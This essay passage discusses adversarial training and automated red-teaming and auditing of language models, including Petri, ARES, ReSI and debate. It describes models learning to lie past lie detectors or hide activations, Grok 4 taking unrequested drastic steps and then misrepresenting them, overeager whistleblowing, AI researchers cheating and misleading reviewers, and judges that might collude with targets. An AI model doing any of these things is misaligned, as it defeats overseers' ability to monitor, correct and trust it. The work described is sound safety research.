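Training flagged models until a detector stops flagging them is riskier than discarding them. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a harmful aim and the detector flags nine of them. If the developers discard those nine, one harmful model remains among 91. If they instead train the nine until none is flagged, and five learn to avoid detection while keeping their aim, six harmful models remain among 100 and the detector flags none of them.

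Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how training responds to such a detector. Theirs was a simple classifier that read the activations in a language model's middle layer. In their scheme, a true answer earned 1 point, a lie that the detector caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie earns

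$$2(1-t)-t = 2-3t$$

This is less than 1 whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies, so honesty earns more on average. But a model that finds a kind of lie the detector always misses can earn 2 every time.

The results fit this reasoning. Some models trained with a form of reinforcement learning that let them try out their own answers ended up lying more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. The same method produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point. A method that learned only from a fixed set of answers kept the rate of undetected lying below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

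The experiment is only indirect evidence about hidden thoughts. Cundy and Gleave used the detector to label training data, and it always read the original model's activations. The trained models learned to write lies that did not trigger the detector, which is different from learning to disguise their own activations.

Latent adversarial training also differs from this setup because it judges the model's responses, not what its activations appear to represent. Making its activations look harmless does not help a model pass if it still misbehaves when the attacker alters them. However, another commenter on Jermyn's essay pointed out that a model could pass by becoming harder to attack instead of safer, for instance by scrambling the activations that control its bad behaviour. Jermyn agreed that training pushes in this direction but did not know how easily a model would learn to do this. A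 stronger attacker would make it harder, and one suggestion was to train the attacker alongside the model. Jermyn also thought the method had to start before a model became robustly deceptive and could not make the model safe afterwards.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replies to the broader objection. He argues that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs and forbid it for internals. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on internals does more harm. Developers could also keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the trained model, though this works only if the training does not teach the model to evade those detectors as well.

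Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes using them to shape what a model learns from each training example. It argues that many attempts to train on a model's internals fail because they oppose what the model is learning from the data. Goodfire's approach might prevent some failures from developing, but the company has a commercial interest in it.

Christiano thought developers should train on failures found by looking inside a model only if they were very confident in their methods. If they had doubts and found even one potential catastrophe, he thought they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

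## How can other AI systems strengthen the search?

Developers can use other AI systems to improve the search for inputs that make a model fail. One system might propose inputs and build realistic situations around them, another might judge responses that people cannot assess on their own, and a third might turn the failures into training data. A system can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. For example, a model can write far more test inputs than people can, but they are of little use if nobody can tell which responses are harmful.

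### Keeping the overseer ahead of the model

Christiano thought adversarial training was much more likely to work if the overseer, the person or system that judges the model, was considerably more capable than the model in training. Such an overseer could realistically recognise a malign failure from an input and output. He suspected that researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined an overseer less capable than the model. That overseer might approve a harmful plan because it couldn't follow the plan's consequences, and the training would then reward more plans like it.

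People will not stay more capable than AI systems indefinitely, so Christiano hoped to rely on amplification, which makes an overseer more capable by giving it AI assistance. Suppose the law firm's email assistant works through a thread of 400 messages in several languages and then sends a file to the other side. A lawyer might need a day to work out whether it was right to send the file. If copies of the model help, one can list everyone who received the file, another can find each message in which the client discussed disclosure, and a third can compare the file with the court's confidentiality order. The lawyer then has only a few short questions to settle.

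If $M_n$ is the current model and $\mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$ is an overseer with its help, the developers repeat the process from one generation to the next:

$$M_n \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Amp}(M_n) \;\rightarrow\; M_{n+1} \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Amp}(M_{n+1}) \;\rightarrow\; \cdots$$

The amplified overseer trains $M_{n+1}$, which then helps the overseer train the next generation. The overseer stays ahead only if this help adds more ability than one generation of training does. The first model must also be one that people can check unaided. Christiano thought that weaker models and a small range of questions might make this first step manageable.

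Shah and colleagues describe a similar idea, in which the previous generation of AI, already aligned, judges the new one. One worry is that no generation will be perfectly aligned, so each may pass on its faults and add its own. But faults could shrink along the chain, because a more capable model is better at finding the inputs on which models go wrong, which lets developers train its successor on a wider range of situations.

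A chain of this kind already exists for attackers. OpenAI trained a series of increasingly strong attackers over six months, ending with GPT-Red, and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.3. These attackers help more with the search than with the judging, because each of their scenarios specifies in advance what counts as a successful attack. In one test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to reprice an expensive item at $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. Those outcomes are obviously wrong, but Christiano was more concerned with responses whose harm only a very capable overseer would notice.

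### Debate

Debate is one way to strengthen the judge. Two copies of a model argue in front of a person, and each earns its reward by exposing flaws in the other's arguments. In the law firm's case, one copy might defend sending the file by pointing to message 212, in which the client agrees to disclosure. The other might reply that message 212 concerns a different file. The lawyer can decide between them by reading one message instead of 400.

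The method tries to create a game that honesty wins, without assuming that either copy is inclined to tell the truth. Theorists have proved results of this kind for idealised debaters, but these results often show only that honesty is a winning strategy, not whether dishonesty could win too. Training may also fail to find the strategies that the theorems describe, and the same is true of Liu and colleagues' theorem about self-play.

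Shah and colleagues point out that people can be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, so breaking a hard question into simple ones doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Debate also doesn't help with an input nobody has tried, because the debaters need a response to argue about.

### How Petri runs an audit

An auditor agent sets up situations in which the target model might misbehave, converses with the target and records what it does. In October 2025, Anthropic released an open-source auditor agent called Petri. Before such tools existed, a researcher testing whether a model would blackmail somebody to protect its goals had to invent a company, write its emails, build the software and read through the results. Petri does most of this from a few sentences of instructions, called a seed.

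An audit of the email assistant could go as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed, such as "Test whether a law firm's assistant sends confidential files outside the firm when the user is in a hurry."
2. The auditor makes a plan. It writes the target's system prompt and defines imaginary tools for reading and sending email.
3. Playing a lawyer, the auditor asks the target to answer somebody outside the firm. When the target opens the mailbox, the auditor makes up the messages. When the target sends an email, the auditor makes up the confirmation, so nothing leaves the simulation.
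4. The auditor adapts to what the target does. If the target asks for permission to attach the file, the auditor can give a vague answer, or roll the conversation back and try a different approach. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it between 0 and 1 on several scales, such as deception and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Researchers use the scores to find the transcripts most worth reading.

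An audit can run for many turns, so it can reach failures that a search over single queries would miss. The experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allowed the auditor up to 30 turns.

Rolling back can make the search much faster. Suppose a failure requires the right move at three points in a conversation, and the auditor has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each. If the auditor starts over after every wrong guess, it needs about 1,000 conversations. If it can see after each move whether the target is becoming more compliant, it can return to the last good point and needs only about 30 attempts. This advantage disappears when the target's responses show no sign of progress, as in the factoring example.

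### What Petri found

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, at about 0.15, and GPT-5 scored only slightly higher. Several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored above 0.4.

The individual transcripts were often more informative than the scores. In some audits, the target worked as an agent inside an invented organisation and came across evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task. Some models tried to report it to outsiders, and did so more often when the system prompt gave them more freedom to act and when the organisation's leaders were involved. Some also tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. A test that used only serious crimes would not have revealed this behaviour. Anthropic suggests that these models were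 partly following a familiar kind of story instead of trying to prevent harm.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and covered new subjects such as collusion between AI agents. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once on every target model, producing 362 transcripts for each target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models. It often took a drastic step nobody had asked for, then misrepresented it when the user asked. A single-question test would have missed this pattern, because the deception came only after the action.

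The new version also tried to make the audits harder to recognise as tests. A classifier checked each of the auditor's moves and sent implausible ones back to be rewritten, and researchers added realistic detail to the seeds. Claude models then remarked less often that they were in a test, but several models also took less initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more ordinary material. A lower score can therefore mean that a model did not notice the opportunity.

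Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Version 3.0 separates the auditor and the target into components that researchers can modify independently. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). The handover matters for the credibility of the scores because Anthropic's own model had come first on a test that Anthropic built.

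An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that customers use. According to Meridian Labs, the target sees its real system prompt and tools, and the auditor plays only the human user. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, which still leaves most audits distinguishable. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from a real coding session, and the auditor then takes over for several turns.

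### How far to trust the scores

Petri's scores depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary, so they do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. If researchers doubled the number of seeds that tempt a model to lie, its average deception score could double without any change in the model. The scores are more useful for comparing models that went through the same audits.

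The launch announcement gives no figure for how often the judge agrees with people. Anthropic later had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 score every transcript, which reduces the influence of any one company's judge. But this doesn't replace a comparison with people, because three language models can agree and still differ from a careful human reader.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a simpler task. Three security researchers labelled 100 responses as safe or unsafe. They agreed with all of the automatic judge's "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" labels. The result is encouraging, but even if the judge had labelled all 100 responses "safe", the $3/n$ rule would only put an upper limit of about 3% on its error rate for that label. Each response also answered a single request, which makes it easier to label than a long transcript in which a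 model may have lied about something it did twenty turns earlier.

A judge's flags can also become less reliable as the target improves. Suppose the judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 600 of 1,000 responses are harmful, it flags 612, and nearly all are real failures. If training reduces the harmful responses to 10, it flags about 40, and about 30 of those are false alarms. A developer who kept training on the flagged responses would then mostly be teaching the target to refuse harmless requests.

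### One attacker for many goals

Most automated attackers learn to produce whatever a particular safety classifier detects, so they are of little use for finding harms it was not built to detect. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, describes an attacker that takes its goal as a written description and can attempt goals that were not in its training.

A large language model first prepares each goal. For "generate malware", it might propose a script that deletes all the files in a user's home folder. It also suggests ways to disguise the request and writes criteria for judging success. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then learns to write the attacks through reinforcement learning. It receives 1 point for success, 0 for failure and −0.2 for an attack in the wrong format. A developer can prepare a new goal in the same way without retraining the attacker.

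| Goals | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.9% | 85.0% |
| New | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Training improved the attacker's success on new goals, but by far less than on familiar ones. A version trained against another target succeeded on 37.8% of attempts at new goals. The two rows are not directly comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals and fixed programs judged the new ones. Those programs can miss a success that takes an unexpected form.

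For some new goals, neither attacker succeeded. The preparation had changed the goal so much that the attacker was pursuing something the program did not check for. A developer who saw only the zero success rate might conclude that the target was safe. Long training also reduced success on some new goals, apparently because the attacker had adapted too closely to the old ones.

The researchers left it to future work to test whether these attacks help train a more robust target. So far, the experiment shows that one attacker can cover kinds of harm it wasn't trained on if someone names them.

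### Systems that write their own repairs

Other systems from 2026 find failures and then repair the target. ARES, by Liang and colleagues, looks for failures in both the target and the reward model whose scores will train it. An attacker combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into one request. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks for a convincing fake video to show to a jury. The attacker also writes a harmful response and a safe one. ARES then checks whether the target responds harmfully and whether the reward model scores the attacker's harmful response above the safe one.

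The method first repairs the reward model, using pairs of responses that the reward model had scored wrongly. It trains the target only after this repair, because a faulty reward model would reinforce some of the behaviour the training is meant to remove. Checking the reward model against ready-made harmful responses also exposes errors that the target has not yet learned to exploit.

In a test on a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, the first search found a failure in 63.5% of its attempts. After one round of repair, a second search found one in 4.3%. On a separate standard set of harmful requests, safe responses rose from 75% to 95%, while wrongful refusals on another test rose from 7% to 10%. Repairing the reward model as well as the target seems to have helped, since repairing both with 2,000 examples gave 91% safe responses, while repairing only the target with 3,000 gave 86%.

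The 4.3% applies only to the kinds of request that ARES can build. The system uses single text messages, and its designers did not intend it to defend against optimised strings such as those from GCG. They also found that many of the remaining failures were ambiguous, and argue that removing them all would cause too many refusals.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a repeated version of the process on an attack not used in training. In each round, three attack programs collect successful attacks on the current model. GPT-4o, acting as an AI researcher, tries different training methods and data mixtures in small experiments, then refines the most promising ones at full scale. The system accepts a new model only if attacks succeed less often and the model still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as the original did. Comparing each candidate with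 the original model, rather than with the previous round's model, prevents small losses from adding up.

The unseen attack, X-Teaming, uses several AI agents to plan an attack and adapt it over many messages. The table shows how often it succeeded. MAGIC is an older method that trains an attacker and a defender together.

| Model | Before training | After MAGIC | After ReSI | Harmless requests answered, before and after ReSI |
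|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 80.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100% | 78.6% | 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7% | 97.5% | 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 35B | 64.8% | Not tested | 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The average success rate across the four models fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. This drop is better evidence of protection against new attacks than a second run of the same search would be. But MAGIC did equally well on Qwen, so the benefit did not come entirely from the AI researcher. Ministral also lost about five percentage points on a test of scientific reasoning.

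ReSI stopped after one to three successful rounds, when no further candidate met its conditions. X-Teaming still succeeded against the resulting models between 17% and 43% of the time.

### Repairing failures that people have already named

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) told AI systems which failure to fix but gave them more freedom to invent the fix. They chose ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, each with several public tests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The copies read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared the results.

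For each test $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

The AI researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. With four tests, a method that closes 80% of the gap on three and none of it on the fourth scores zero, while one that closes 20% on all four scores 0.2. This measure rewards changes in behaviour that carry over from one test to another. When the researchers used only one test per problem, the improvement did not generalise.

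For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the target on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. Results on Petri audits, which nobody had used to select the methods, improved for almost every problem. The methods beat proposals from 28 human researchers, although the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues also tried a setup closer to Christiano's chain, but with the weaker model as the overseer. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general index of ability. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. An overseer apparently doesn't have to be more capable than the target when the failures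 are familiar and an audit can detect them.

These systems cannot work on a failure that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first problem for future work, because the systems have nothing to improve without a test. The systems also settled on a narrow range of methods, much as automated attacks do. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used versions of the same technique, which was already prominent in the published research.

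### Shared blind spots and friendly judges

A helper may overlook the same failures as the target, especially if it is a copy of it. Self-play left KataGo with weaknesses that it never learned to exploit, and two language models trained on similar text could likewise both overlook the same kind of request. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex improved programs and wrote checks to detect their failures. In four of five settings, its checks missed between 52% and 89% of the failures. Once Codex was told what to look for, it wrote checks that caught them, so it already had the ability to detect these failures but had not used it. The failures were in programs rather than models, but an auditor that writes its own tests could have the same problem.

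Using helpers from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because their models learn from much of the same text and published research. Liang and colleagues had a second model, from another developer, check their judge's labels, and it agreed with 97% to 98% of them. That agreement is much more reassuring if the two judges make different mistakes.

Training on a judge's scores also rewards the judge's mistakes, so an error that affects one response in a thousand at first can become far more common. Repairing the judge, as ARES does, is also adversarial training and has the same coverage problem, because it fixes only the mistakes that the attacker provokes.

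The judge might also side with the target on purpose, which is more worrying. If a model has a harmful aim, a copy of it acting as judge probably has the same aim and might approve the target's bad behaviour. Two copies in a debate might agree to stay silent about a flaw. Debate rewards each copy for breaking the agreement, but this works only if the copies care about the reward and the person can verify the accusation.

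Ordinary current models show little sign of hiding their own failures when they act as the judge. In the NVIDIA experiments, attackers generally learned better when the target judged its own responses than when a standard judge did, which suggests that the targets were not hiding failures. But a model that isn't scheming has no reason to hide them, so the result is only weak evidence about how a scheming model would behave.

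AI researchers sometimes cheat for simpler reasons. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, the AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer, for instance by planning to defend forbidden training data as a general exercise. None of the top three methods came from these deceptions. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the count might omit cheating that the model tends to excuse or overlook. Chen and colleagues also say their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

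### What more help can and cannot reach

AI systems help most when a search misses failures because tests are slow and expensive. If an audit takes ten minutes, a thousand AI auditors can run about 53 million in a year. A failure that occurs in one audit in a million would turn up about 50 times, whereas a human team running a thousand audits would probably never see it. AI auditors can also build long and unusual situations that people would not have time to write, and a stronger judge can detect harm in responses that would otherwise pass.

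The same thousand auditors would make no progress on factoring RSA-2048. Amplification can make the judge excellent, but it does not help here because the attacker still cannot find an input that triggers the failure. Less extreme triggers pose the same difficulty to a lesser degree. An overseer might immediately see that the email assistant should not have sent a file, yet never think of the circumstances in which it would send one.

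Some failures fall between these two cases because a helper could find them but doesn't look for them. Petri begins with seeds, and people wrote most of the ideas behind them. Anthropic advises seed writers to draw on real incidents and to include behaviour that may matter only for more capable future models. It also suggests trying drafts on older models that misbehave more readily. This quickly shows whether a seed works, but it favours failures that older models already had. Researchers could therefore discard a seed that would have revealed a failure found only in a new model.

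More capable auditors may help with evaluation awareness, but the target is also becoming more capable. Even a very capable auditor can't supply real events from a future year.

### Keeping the final check out of training

Shah and colleagues want final assurance, the evidence that a finished model is safe enough, to rest on methods that the developers did not use in training, because training changes what a good result means. A model that behaves well under Petri before being trained on Petri's scores probably does so for reasons that also apply elsewhere. After that training, it may behave well because it has learned what Petri's auditor tends to do and what the judge tends to penalise.

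Chen and colleagues used Petri in two ways. With small models, they trained with public tests and kept Petri for the end, so its audits were an independent check. When Sonnet 5 repaired the early version of Opus 4.8, it used Petri to choose among its solutions, and Petri also supplied the final figure of 65%. That figure shows that the repair worked by the measure used to select it, but it is weaker evidence about how the model would behave under a different auditor or with real users.

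Holding out some test cases is only a partial solution. Suppose a developer trains on failures from 120 of Petri's 181 seeds and tests on the other 61. The test situations are new, but the auditor still writes in the same style and the judge misses the same kinds of failure. A model that had learned to exploit the judge would pass both sets. ARES has a related weakness because Liang and colleagues used the same judging instructions to select failures and to score the repaired model.

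A more independent check would use another auditor, another judge and people who had no part in the training. Shah and colleagues recommend that a separate team of experts or an outside partner test safeguards against misuse, so that the testers don't share the builders' blind spots. The testers should also receive advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because the attacker might spend far more time on the task.

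The separation is hard to maintain if the final check finds a problem. The developers will want to train on the failure, and once they do, passing the same check is no longer independent evidence. They then need another method that has not been used in training, and they may have only a few. Choosing the best of several finished models by their results on the final check also makes it somewhat less independent, even if nobody has trained on examples from it.
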